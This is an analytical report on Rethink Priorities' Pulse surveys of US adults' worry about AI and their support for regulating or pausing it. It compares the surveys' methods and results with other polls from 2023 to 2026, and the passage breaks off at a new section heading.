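# Rethink Priorities' polling on AI risk attitudes, 2024 to 2025

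## What is the Pulse survey, and how are its estimates made?

Pulse is a repeated survey of US adults on effective altruism, charitable causes and artificial intelligence. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, has published two rounds. Wave 1 surveyed 4,890 people from July to September 2024, and Wave 2 surveyed about 5,600 from February to April 2025. Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and a community whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of them support work on global poverty, farmed animal welfare, and dangers to the long-term future such as pandemics and advanced AI. Rethink Priorities belongs to that community and set up Pulse to learn how the wider public sees the movement and its concerns.

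### The pollster and its questions

Peter Wildeford and Marcus A. Davis founded Rethink Priorities in 2018 to do comparative research for people deciding where charitable money should go. *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* (Davis, kierangreig and colleagues, 2025) describes Rethink Priorities' survey team as an on-demand research arm for organisations that cannot run such studies themselves. The team polls the public, surveys experts, tests messages and tracks the effective altruism (EA) community, mostly on private commission. It is small, with estimated expenses of $355,000 for 2025. Jamie Elsey conducted the analyses and wrote the Wave 2 reports, and David Moss edited and reviewed them. The team posts its results on the EA Forum, where Elsey signs as Jamie E.

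Rethink Priorities' *Pulse*, the full report on Wave 1, covers much more than AI. Respondents rated ten cause areas (problems that donors or governments might work on, such as cancer research, climate change or AI risk). They said whether they had heard of effective altruism and of people and organisations connected with it, whether they had given to charity in the past year, and whether they had consulted a charity evaluator first. On AI, they reported how much they worry about its effects on their lives and on society, and how much they agreed with three statements about its development. For the 2025 round, *Wave 2 of Pulse* lists new questions on donation plans after the cuts to USAID, the American foreign aid agency, and on messages about animal welfare.

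Few respondents see every question. In Wave 1, the team asked 60% of the sample whether they supported donations to each cause and the other 40% how important each cause was. Rethink Priorities reports that 2,818 people rated the AI statements in Wave 2, and that half of them saw one wording of the statement on AI ethics and half saw another. A Wave 2 figure can therefore be based on 5,600 people, half of them, or a quarter, depending on the question.

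### From a monthly survey to two waves

The series on AI worry began before Pulse. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reported an April 2023 poll of 2,444 adults. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Jamie E and Moss, 2023) covered a second poll, held on 2 and 3 June, which focused on a statement by the Center for AI Safety that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. Both polls included the worry question that Pulse later repeated, so they serve as its baseline.

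Moss and Jamie E (2022) introduced Pulse in *Announcing EA Pulse, large monthly US surveys on EA*, as a twelve-month trial with several thousand respondents a month. The FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was to pay for it, but the exchange collapsed that November and the funding fell through. A year after the first announcement, Moss and Jamie E (2023) reported in *Re-announcing Pulse* that they had found other funding for one year and had cut the schedule to four waves a year to make it last. They noted that the delay had made them miss the FTX crisis, when tracking effective altruism's reputation would have been most useful, and the rise in public interest in AI risk during 2023.

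The survey did not keep even to its quarterly schedule. Wave 1 went into the field ten months after the re-announcement, and Wave 2 about seven months after that. In a comment under Jamie E and Moss (2024), *Pulse 2024*, Moss explained that monthly polling would have let the team follow reactions to particular events, such as the release of a new language model, and that a quarterly survey makes this less feasible. Seven-month gaps make it harder still. The Wave 2 report on AI described a third wave planned for later in 2025, which was to settle whether worry had levelled off. Davis and colleagues, writing in November 2025, listed only the second wave among the year's work, and no Wave 3 report seems to have appeared as of early December 2026. This is a serious shortfall for a project conceived as a tracker, since two waves yield only one measurement of change.

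### How Wave 1 found and screened its respondents

Wave 1 recruited respondents from opt-in panels supplied by the company CloudResearch. These panels consist of people who have signed up to take online surveys, whereas a random sample is drawn from the whole population. After a pilot that began on 18 July 2024, the main survey ran in English only from 25 July to 16 September. Panel members learned the subject only after entering the survey, which was meant to avoid attracting people with a special interest in charity.

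CloudResearch used quotas to recruit a sample that would roughly match the Census Bureau's figures for age, sex, race and ethnicity, household income, region and education. The team added a quota for party identification based on Gallup's polling. The quotas were meant to prevent large imbalances in the sample, and later statistical adjustments corrected for smaller ones. Screening removed about four in ten of the people who started the survey.

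| Stage | People left | Removed at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Entered the survey | 8,034 | – |
| Passed the first attention checks and did not quit | 5,627 | 2,407 |
| Passed checks for bots, duplicates and fraud | 5,207 | 420 |
| Passed the final quality screen | 4,890 | 317 |

The final screen caught people who repeatedly failed to tick items almost everybody should tick, or repeatedly claimed to know things the team had made up. This filter makes sense for a survey that asks people what they have heard of, because somebody who ticks everything would inflate the estimated awareness of every obscure organisation on the list.

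About three quarters of the losses came at the earliest stage, which includes both people who failed an attention check and people who chose to leave. Dropping careless respondents improves the data, but people who quit after learning what the survey was about may differ in outlook from those who stayed, and no later correction can recover their answers. In the April 2023 poll, 2,444 of 2,523 respondents (97%) remained in the sample. Elsey and Moss recruited them without quotas through Prolific, which runs its own checks on participants. The much heavier losses in Wave 1 may reflect lower-quality panels, stricter screening or both. Whatever the reason, the April 2023 poll and Pulse drew respondents from different sources, which could affect any comparison of their results.

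### Multilevel regression and poststratification

Rethink Priorities estimates national opinion from the survey responses using multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), which models answers by demographic group and then weights the groups by their share of the population.

The weighting is the easier part to follow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of adults have a university degree, but 700 of a poll's 1,000 respondents do. Suppose also that 50% of the graduates in the poll worry about AI, compared with 30% of the non-graduates.

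| Group | Share of sample | Share of population | Worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Non-graduates | 30% | 60% | 30% |

A simple count finds 350 worried graduates and 90 worried non-graduates, or 44% of the sample. Poststratification keeps the rate within each group but weights the groups by their shares of the population, which gives 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 30% = 38%. The six-point difference is entirely due to the poll having too many graduates.

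Wave 1 corrects for state, region, age, education, household income, sex, race and party identification, along with the state's Republican vote share in 2020. Even with only four brackets each for age, education and income, combining these with fifty states and the District of Columbia, two sexes and three party groups gives 19,584 groups, before race is included. Most would contain no respondents. Multilevel regression deals with this by estimating how each trait is related to the answer across the whole sample, and by pulling the estimates for groups with few respondents towards the overall pattern. If nine of the twelve respondents in a small state are worried, the estimate for that state falls between the overall pattern and 75%, and it would be closer to 75% if the state's sample were larger.

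The team then uses the fitted model to make a prediction for every combination of traits, including those with no respondents, and averages the predictions, weighting each by the number of Americans with that combination. The population counts come from the Census Bureau's 2022 American Community Survey. That survey does not ask about party, so the counts are partly estimates: the team used another regression to estimate how each demographic group divides between Democrats, Republicans and independents. Wave 2 used the same main traits (Jamie E and Moss, 2025, *Wave 2 of Pulse*).

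Each result has a central estimate and a 95% highest density interval, the narrowest range that contains 95% of the probability given the model and the data. Some analyses, including the comparisons between cause areas in Wave 1, use a simpler weighting method called raking, which adjusts respondents' weights one trait at a time until the sample matches the population on each trait.

### Probability of superiority

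Many Pulse findings are comparisons: one cause against another, or one year against another. The team often expresses them as a probability of superiority, the chance that one rating is higher than another, with ties counted as half. For ratings X and Y,

PS = P(X > Y) + ½ P(X = Y).

A value of 0.5 means no difference, 1 means X is always higher, and 0 means it never is. When the same people rate two causes, X and Y are one person's ratings of them. In comparisons between years, X and Y are the answers of two people, one drawn at random from each survey. The measure suits answers such as "a fair amount" and "a lot", which have an order but no fixed distance between them.

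Ties make this measure easy to misread. Rethink Priorities gives a value of 0.58 for worry about AI in Wave 1 compared with April 2023. The published answer percentages imply that the 2024 respondent was more worried in about 43% of random pairs, less worried in about 28% and equally worried in the remaining 29%. Adding half of the ties to the 43% gives roughly 58%. In the Wave 2 report, Rethink Priorities interprets values of 0.57 and 0.59 as meaning that some 57% to 59% of adults had probably grown more worried between 2023 and 2025. The values cannot show what share of individuals changed their minds, because they count half of the ties as increases and compare different people. In the Wave 1 report, Rethink Priorities similarly interprets a value of about 0.75 as meaning that around 75% of adults would rate cancer research as more important than farmed animal welfare. The true share who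 would rate it strictly higher is smaller if some people rate the two equally.

### What the correction cannot reach

MRP corrects only for the traits in the model. In the invented poll above, the estimate of 38% assumes that the non-graduates who answered resemble non-graduates in general. If 45% of non-graduates in the country are worried, and the less worried ones are more likely to join survey panels, the true figure is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 45% = 47%. The estimate stays at 38%, and its interval doesn't account for the error. A larger sample from the same panel would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate. The Wave 1 report warns that the full uncertainty is greater than the statistical margins of error. It adds that estimates for rare things, such as knowledge of effective altruism, are less stable because a small group of well-informed respondents can shift them.

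Elsey and Moss defend MRP by citing its record of forecasting elections from unrepresentative samples, which only partly supports using it to estimate worry about AI. Party identification and past voting in a state strongly predict how people vote, so correcting for them removes much of the bias, and the election result then shows how well the method did. Estimates of worry about AI can't be checked this way. In April 2023, Elsey and Moss also found relatively little variation in that worry between demographic groups. When a trait barely predicts an answer, reweighting by it barely changes the estimate, so the estimate still reflects whatever is peculiar about people who take online surveys.

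Panel members may spend more time online than other people, which could bias a survey about AI. Rethink Priorities tested this in 2023 by asking respondents how often they used the internet and adding the answers to an alternative set of weights. The results were nearly the same as with MRP. Where infrequent users did differ, they tended to be more concerned about AI, so an overly online sample would if anything understate public concern. However, the test could not include people who never go online, about 7% of adults according to the Pew figure that Rethink Priorities cites, and it covered a single poll on Prolific, not the CloudResearch panels used for Wave 1.

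Rethink Priorities is part of the EA movement, whose reputation Pulse measures. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a major funder of both EA and AI safety work, paid for Wave 1. It also commissions other research from Rethink Priorities, and it is one of the organisations whose name recognition Pulse measures. The 2022 announcement presented the survey as a way to track "movement building efforts" and spot risks to the movement, and Moss expected its main users to be EA organisations and decision-makers.

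None of this suggests that anyone tampered with the numbers. A pollster with a stake in the results has the most room to influence them earlier, when choosing and wording the questions. Examples include which three views of AI respondents get to rate, and how a short description introduces effective altruism to someone who has never heard of it. The team has been fairly open about these choices. It published the full Wave 1 questionnaire, tables comparing the raw sample with its demographic targets, and a methods statement that follows the disclosure items of the American Association for Public Opinion Research. It also published results that were probably unwelcome to the movement, such as how few Americans know it exists, and warned readers that its question about giving away 10% of one's income was more forcefully worded than real giving pledges. Readers can therefore judge every question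 for slant. Checking the estimates is harder because the methods statement links to the questionnaire and demographic tables, but not to the individual responses or code that outsiders would need to rerun the model.

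## How worried are Americans about AI, and has that changed since 2023?

Rethink Priorities estimates that in early 2025 about 44% of US adults worried at least a fair amount about AI in their daily lives, up from 28% in April 2023. Most of the increase came before Wave 1 in the summer of 2024. The size of the increase is less certain than the published intervals suggest, and other pollsters who repeated their own questions over the same period found no such rise.

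### What the question asks

Elsey and Moss wrote their worry question in response to an April 2023 YouGov poll that asked Americans how concerned they were that AI might end the human race. In that poll, 18% were very concerned and 28% were somewhat concerned. Elsey and Moss thought people could take the YouGov question as asking how probable extinction is, how terrible it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. They therefore used two separate questions. One asked how much people worry, in their daily lives, about the negative effects of AI on their own life and on society, and the other asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

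The worry question doesn't measure whether people are aware of AI risk or believe in it. Someone convinced that AI will destroy humanity by 2070 may rarely think about it, while a translator who has never heard of extinction risk may worry every day about losing their job. The question also covers all negative effects together, so people who answer "a lot" could be worried about layoffs, faked videos or catastrophe.

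Rethink Priorities analyzed the April 2023 data to see which other opinions about AI went along with worry, after adjusting for demographics. Expecting AI to do more harm than good had the strongest link, followed by expecting extinction within 50 years and then expecting AI to surpass human intelligence. The team suggested that people find job losses and similar harms easier to imagine than extinction. It also acknowledged that the harm question may simply be a catch-all for everything people dislike about AI, which would help explain its close link with worry.

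### The answers from 2023 to 2025

| Answer | April 2023 | June 2023 | Wave 1 (2024) | Wave 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 27% | 24% | 19% | 19% |
| Only a little bit | 44% | 44% | 41% | 37% |
| A fair amount | 21% | 24% | 27% | 29% |
| A lot | 7% | – | 11% | – |
| Nearly all the time | under 1% | – | 3% | – |
| Top two answers combined | about 8% | about 8% | 14% | about 15% |

The combined figures for June 2023 and Wave 2 are what remains after subtracting the other answers from 100%.

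Fewer people reported no worry in Wave 1 of Pulse than in April 2023, and the share worrying a lot or more nearly doubled, though from a low base. Between the two waves, the main change was a small shift from "only a little bit" to "a fair amount". In 2025, 56% still gave one of the two lowest answers.

Rethink Priorities summarises these changes as probabilities of superiority, in which 0.5 means no difference. Wave 2 scores 0.59 against April 2023, 0.57 against June 2023 and 0.51 against Wave 1. The interval for the last figure is 0.50 to 0.52, so worry may not have increased between the two waves. The change from April to June 2023 was about as small, at 0.52, and Jamie E and Moss said it might be negligible or even a slight fall. Nearly all of the measured increase therefore happened in the fourteen months between the June 2023 poll and Wave 1.

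Rethink Priorities also switched its source of respondents in those fourteen months, from Prolific to the CloudResearch panels. If CloudResearch's members are more worried about AI than Prolific's, for reasons unrelated to age, income, party and the other traits in the model, part of the jump comes from the switch. If they are less worried, the true rise was larger than the polls show. Asking the worry question on both panels in the same month would have been an inexpensive way to measure the difference.

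### What a probability of superiority of 0.58 means

The answer percentages are enough to reconstruct the 0.58 for Wave 1 against April 2023. For each answer, the calculation multiplies the share of 2024 respondents who gave it by the share of April 2023 respondents who gave a less worried one.

| Answer in 2024 | Share in 2024 | Share less worried in April 2023 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 19% | 0% | 0% |
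| Only a little bit | 41% | 27% | 11.1% |
| A fair amount | 27% | 71% | 19.2% |
| A lot | 11% | 92% | 10.1% |
| Nearly all the time | 3% | 99% | 3.0% |

The products add up to roughly 43%, the share of pairs in which the 2024 respondent worries more. Ties make up another 29% or so, and adding half of them brings the total to 0.58. Most ties are pairs in which both people worry "only a little bit" (41% × 44% = 18% of all pairs).

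Because each pair compares two different people, neither 58% nor 43% is the share of adults who became more worried. The change between April 2023 and Wave 1 could have come from about 12% of adults moving from the two lowest answers to the three highest while everyone else answered as before. At the other extreme, about two thirds of adults could have become more worried while the rest became less worried.

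The same calculation for April 2023 and Wave 2 shows the 2025 respondent worrying more in about 44% of pairs, equally in 29% and less in 27%. The Wave 2 report presents its 0.59 as 59% of adults, which is about fifteen points too high even as a share of random pairs. The team knew the correct reading, because Jamie E and Moss had described the measure in June 2023 in terms of two people picked at random and explained in a footnote how it treats ties.

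### Which groups worry more

In Wave 2, women were more likely than men to worry at least a fair amount, and people with lower household incomes were more likely to do so than those with higher incomes. Democrats worried most, followed by independents and then Republicans.

The report contradicts itself on race. Its summary lists white adults among the more worried groups, but its main text says that non-white respondents worried more. The main text is probably right, because Rethink Priorities also remarks there that it is somewhat surprising that Asian Americans worried more than white adults, given that Asian Americans also slightly favoured speeding up AI development.

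These differences seem to have grown since 2023, when Elsey and Moss found relatively little variation between groups. People with higher incomes were then slightly more likely to choose "only a little bit" over "not at all". This finding and the seemingly opposite 2025 pattern could both be true if richer people cluster around mild worry and poorer people are more often at either end of the scale.

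YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also found this party difference. In September 2026, it reported that 53% of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

### Why worry rose

When a reader of the Wave 1 results asked why worry was increasing, Moss replied that Rethink Priorities' surveys had not directly examined this. He offered some related evidence from June 2023, when the team asked people why they agreed with the CAIS statement, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Some cited warnings from technology experts, some had seen *The Terminator*, and others thought AI was learning faster than people could handle. These reasons for agreeing with the statement in June 2023 may have little to do with why worry grew over the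 following year.

The two Pulse reports give explanations of the trend that are in tension. The Wave 1 report suggests that growing use of tools such as ChatGPT, along with media coverage of possible harms, may have made people more worried. The Wave 2 report suggests that worry may be levelling off as people get used to these tools. Familiarity could alarm people at first and reassure them later, but that explanation needs independent support because it fits both a rise in worry and a halt.

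There is some support for the idea that using AI makes people less worried about it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults from a random-sample panel in June and July 2026. It found that 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to affect the United States negatively over the next ten years, compared with 29% of heavy users. But people who dislike AI presumably avoid using it, so the gap does not show that using AI reduces worry.

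### Has worry levelled off?

Rethink Priorities tentatively suggested that concern about AI had plateaued, based on the single small change between its two waves, and added that a major AI event could move opinion again. Without a third wave, the only available test is other pollsters' work. None of them uses the Pulse question, so their results can be compared with Pulse's only on the direction of change within each series, not on levels of concern.

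The longest series comes from the Pew Research Center, which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026) give the results for every year since 2021 in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports on a question that Gallup and Bentley University ask about whether AI does more harm than good. In spring 2026, YouGov asked 1,099 adult citizens a question about AI and the end of the human race, similar to one it had asked in April 2023 (YouGov, 2026).

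| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities: worry at least a fair amount | 28% (April), 32% (June) | 41% | 44% | – |
| McClain and Park: more concerned than excited | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| YouGov: very or somewhat concerned that AI will end humanity | 46% | – | – | 45% |

Pew's figures fit a plateau in concern well, but they are hard to reconcile with the rise that supposedly preceded it. Concern in Pew's polls jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has hardly moved since. Pew found no increase between 2023 and 2024, when Rethink Priorities found its largest one. Gallup's measure fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025, while worry rose in Rethink Priorities' polls.

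One explanation is the change of panel. Another is that worry could have deepened among people who were already concerned, without much change in how many were concerned. The Pulse question would register that change, but Pew asks which of two feelings is stronger, so a person whose mild concern became serious would give the same answer both times. Both explanations are plausible, and no published analysis separates them. The sixteen-point rise since April 2023 is therefore weaker evidence than its narrow statistical intervals suggest.

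The 2026 evidence on whether concern has plateaued is mixed. YouGov's extinction figures are almost the same as three years earlier, although a poll with a margin of error of 3.8 points could easily miss a modest shift. The Annenberg survey is better suited to detecting change because it interviewed 1,241 people twice, in February to March and again in June to July. The share expecting AI to affect the country negatively went from 42% to 40%, which is within the margin of error, and the answers of the people interviewed twice showed no significant shift either. Over the same four months, opposition to building new data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61%, which suggests that attitudes to a concrete, local issue can change quickly even when general views of AI do not.

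Americans have also become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. Gallup found that 79% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. McClain and Park report a similar rise on a question about the next twenty years, from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

Pew's national figure was flat, but concern moved in opposite directions in different age groups. The share more concerned than excited rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026 among adults under 30, and fell from 56% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Gallup also found its largest increase of the past year among young adults, with the share seeing more harm than good rising from 36% to 47%. By September 2026, YouGov was describing concern as rising quickly.

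The suggestion that concern about AI had plateaued was reasonable in 2025, and it still matched responses to Pew's broad question in June 2026. But young adults have become more worried, and people's expectations for jobs have become more pessimistic. Rethink Priorities has published no newer data on daily worry, so it is unknown whether that has risen too.

### Belief in extinction and everyday worry

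Other polls find much more concern about AI than Pulse does. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in September that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. YouGov's figure from the spring was 45%. Warnings about rogue AI agents were in the news between the two polls, which may explain some of the gap, but the wording surely matters too. It is easier to be concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" survival than that it "will cause the end" of the human race, as YouGov put it. YouGov also let people answer "not sure", which 18% did.

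Neither figure measures how often people think about the danger. In April 2023, Elsey and Moss estimated that 22% of adults considered extinction from AI within 50 years at least moderately likely, but fewer than 10% worried a lot about AI for any reason. In the June 2023 poll, half of adults put the chance of extinction by 2100 at about 15% or more, yet 68% worried only a little or not at all. Elsey and Moss cautioned that people may not mean such numbers very literally. Even those who do can go about their daily lives, as most people did under the threat of nuclear war.

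Americans can take the danger from AI seriously without making it a political priority. In an overview of earlier US polls, AI Impacts, a research group, reported that most people agreed with the CAIS statement but were more concerned about nuclear war, climate change and pandemics when pollsters asked about AI alongside other threats. Fewer than 1% named AI as the most important political issue, though far more express concern when pollsters ask about it.

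Pollsters' prompting probably explains much of this. In spring 2026, YouGov asked about specific harms, and 63% of respondents said they were very concerned about faked video and audio, 54% about loss of privacy and 45% about AI replacing human jobs. Only 14% of employed people were very concerned that they would lose their own job, hours or pay because of AI. The Pulse question falls between these approaches. It names AI, which makes people more likely to think of something worrying about it, but it asks about daily life, which discourages them from endorsing every danger they can imagine.

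It is hard to say whether 44% on the Pulse question is a lot without responses to the same question about crime or medical bills. Rethink Priorities acknowledged in 2023 that it had not asked how much people worry about other issues.

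## Do the results show support for regulating or slowing AI?

In 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 70% of US adults wanted federal regulation of AI and 51% supported a pause on some AI research. The published Pulse results contain no comparable question. Those results show that Americans prefer caution about AI to acceleration, but not which rules they want. Newer polls by other organisations consistently find majorities for regulation. Support for banning more powerful AI is much less stable, ranging from 21% to 63% within a single survey, depending on the alternative offered.

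### What the 2023 polls found

In its April 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities told respondents that some technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause on certain kinds of AI research, and that other technology leaders disagreed. It estimated that 51% of adults supported the pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. YouGov had recently found between 58% and 61% in favour, using three wordings. Rethink Priorities suggested that its more neutral wording might explain the lower figure. This can only be part of the explanation, because one of YouGov's wordings also included a statement of opposition, and support was still 60%.

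The same poll asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices. An estimated 70% said yes and 21% said no. When Monmouth University asked Americans a very similar question in January 2023, only 55% were in favour and 41% were opposed. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which sounds more alarming and should, if anything, have raised support for regulation. The 15-point gap is far larger than sampling error would produce, so the 70% is a rough figure.

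People who wanted regulation did not necessarily expect a catastrophe. Support for a pause was associated with worry about AI and belief in extinction, but Rethink Priorities found no robust link between either of these and support for FDA-style regulation. Among all adults, 48% expected AI to do more good than harm. Given the overall level of support for regulation, at least 18% of adults must have held this view and also favoured regulation.

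In June 2023, 59% of adults agreed with the CAIS statement and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities warned that people who agreed might not support specific policies to reduce the risk, and that people who disagreed might support some of them. It was less careful in the headline of a September 2023 press release, which said that most Americans support AI regulation, "believing that AI risk mitigation is a global priority". The figures on regulation and on the CAIS statement come from separate polls, so they can't show that people held one view because of the other.

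To learn why people rejected the statement, the team recruited another 1,101 people through Prolific and classified the explanations of the 342 who disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 36% of them thought other problems mattered more, often naming climate change. Another 23% did not believe that AI would cause extinction, and 22% said it was not a threat yet, though some people gave more than one reason. Younger respondents mentioned other priorities more often than older ones (43% versus 28%). These percentages come from a small, unweighted sample, but the comments are still useful. Many people objected to the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics, and one who dismissed extinction still wanted AI "carefully used and monitored". The objection that AI is not a threat yet has probably weakened the most since 2023, when one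 respondent supported it by complaining that Siri could not reliably take dictation.

### Pulse's stance items

Pulse asked respondents to rate broad statements about AI from -3 (disagree) to +3 (agree). The table paraphrases the four statements in Wave 2.

| Stance item | Content | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Biased algorithms, privacy violations and similar problems are a concern | 1.4 |
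| AI poses significant danger | Advanced AI could seriously endanger humanity, which calls for research, regulation or pauses | 1.2 |
| Ethics over speculation | Problems such as bias and privacy deserve more attention than speculative harms | 1.0 |
| AI acceleration | AI development should speed up to bring benefits, instead of focusing on risks | -0.3 |

Each respondent saw only one of the two ethics items. The danger item fell from first in Wave 1 to second in Wave 2, but only because the new "Ethics" item ranked above it. Ratings of the three older items were essentially unchanged, apart from a very slight rise for acceleration.

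Older adults, especially those over 65, agreed most with the risk items, and women agreed more than men. In Wave 1, Jamie E and Moss found that every age group leaned against acceleration. By Wave 2, 18- to 24-year-olds and Asian Americans slightly favoured it. Support for the ethics item hardly varied by race in Wave 1, though white adults were the only group who reliably rated danger above ethics. The team had considered whether racial minorities would put more weight on ethics, since they may face more algorithmic bias.

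Rethink Priorities found little sign that the public treats catastrophic risks and present harms as rivals for attention, as researchers and campaigners sometimes do. In Wave 1, people who agreed more with the danger item also tended to agree more that ethics should come before speculative harms (a rank correlation of 0.49, on a scale from -1 to 1). Agreement with the acceleration item correlated negatively with agreement with the danger item (-0.34) and the ethics item (-0.18). The team concluded that people who agree with both the danger and ethics items may be alert to harm from AI in general.

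The Wave 2 wording experiment offers some support. Average agreement was 0.4 points higher when the ethics item did not downplay speculative harms, and Rethink Priorities took this as evidence that people care about both kinds of risk. However, a comparative statement gives people an extra reason to disagree, because someone with no opinion about catastrophe might still hesitate to say that one problem deserves more attention than another.

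### Could people just be agreeing with everything?

Some survey respondents tend to agree with any statement they are shown. This tendency would create a positive correlation between danger and ethics even if people's views on the two were unrelated. But it would also push the correlations with acceleration upwards, and those were negative, so it cannot fully explain the results.

The three correlations even put a rough ceiling on it. Suppose that the habit raises all three ratings alike, is unrelated to people's real views, and accounts for a share *a* of the variation in each rating. It then adds *a* to every correlation. Without it, the link between danger and acceleration would be -0.34 - *a*, and this cannot be larger in size than the variation left over, 1 - *a*. Hence

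0.34 + *a* ≤ 1 - *a*,

so *a* is at most 0.33. Even at that limit, 0.16 of the 0.49 correlation between danger and ethics would remain. The calculation treats rank correlations as ordinary ones, so the exact numbers matter less than the conclusion that some of the link reflects real opinion.

A tendency to endorse anything that sounds responsible is harder to rule out. Both risk items urge caution and the acceleration item rejects it, so this tendency would produce the same pattern Rethink Priorities found. Including a statement that AI is unlikely ever to endanger humanity would have helped test for this. Respondents could also support attention to every risk without giving anything up, so their answers don't show which they would prioritize if money or political effort were limited.

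### Why the danger item is not a vote for regulation

The danger item combines a belief about AI with several possible responses to it. People can agree with it whether they want more safety research but no new laws, licences for AI developers, or an immediate stop to all frontier development. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous but expects regulation to make things worse has no obvious answer. The mean of 1.2 therefore doesn't show how many of those who agreed wanted a pause.

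People content with the present pace should also disagree that AI development ought to speed up, so disagreement doesn't show support for slowing down. The average rating of -0.3 was also close to neutral. Questions about pace are more informative. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow.

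Rethink Priorities concluded from Wave 1 that the public is "receptive to possible regulatory approaches". This fairly summarizes the general mood, and the 2023 results support it. However, the danger item is not evidence of support for any particular bill.

### Policy polls from 2025 and 2026

Several organisations have since asked about policy more directly, including some that have their own position on it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to steer AI away from large-scale risks, commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. The institute also organised a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, released alongside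 the polling. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% of respondents said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34% said its development should wait until it is confirmed to be safe and controllable.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm's full presentation of the results, gives reasons to discount these numbers somewhat. Respondents first read descriptions of advanced AI, including a passage that mentioned enormous benefits from superhuman systems but also warned that critics see "extreme risks" in them. They then rated several approaches separately, and two that differ greatly in strictness, regulating AI like pharmaceuticals and regulating it like software, both ranked in the top three. Among people who work on AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted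 development and even more supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both.

The institute's claim that only 5% support the status quo is also too strong. That figure covers people who want development to go as quickly as possible. Leaving development to normal business processes is arguably a better description of the status quo, and including people who favor that brings the share to 17% for AI that matches human experts and 16% for superhuman AI.

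The AI Policy Institute avoided some of these problems in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) by making people choose. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters through opt-in panels in June 2026. The institute describes its research as independent, but the report is plainly sympathetic to mandatory safety rules.

| Choice | Support for the more popular option | Support for the other option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
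| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% for standards | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% for standards | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% for the ban | 17% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% for required review | 22% | 13% |

The ban would have stopped companies from building systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. It drew 63% support when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards. Most people who chose the ban over no regulation therefore probably wanted some regulation and would have accepted something milder. The 78% result is the least informative of the four, because the standards option mentioned preventing bioweapons and the loss of human control, while the alternative left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. Some policymakers do favour voluntary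 review, and required review still beat it by 43 points.

The majorities grew when the AI Policy Institute dropped the alternatives and asked people to agree or disagree. In that format, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. In September 2026, Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that Data for Progress had asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The plan would pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator sets rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. In that poll, 68% were in favour and 25% against. Respondents to this poll also had no milder option to choose, and the AI Policy Institute's results suggest that many would have taken one.

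After its April 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities predicted that more extreme positions on AI might have little mass appeal. By 2026 this prediction was wrong in polls that asked about a strict measure by itself, but it still held in polls where people could choose moderate rules. Support for a pause was 51% in 2023, 64% in 2025 and 68% in 2026, but each poll described a different pause, so the size of any real change is unknown.

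People agree less on who should regulate AI. In a Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development of AI to rapid development, but they split over who should oversee it: 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The industry comes first only because the vote for government is divided among three answers. Together they total 61%, almost the same as the 62% in the AI Policy Institute's survey who preferred government-led standards to company-led ones. Steven Kull, who directs the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland, drew a similar conclusion from a summer 2025 survey of 1,202 adults, saying that people are wary of government regulation but warier of unconstrained AI.

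### AI risk as a cause

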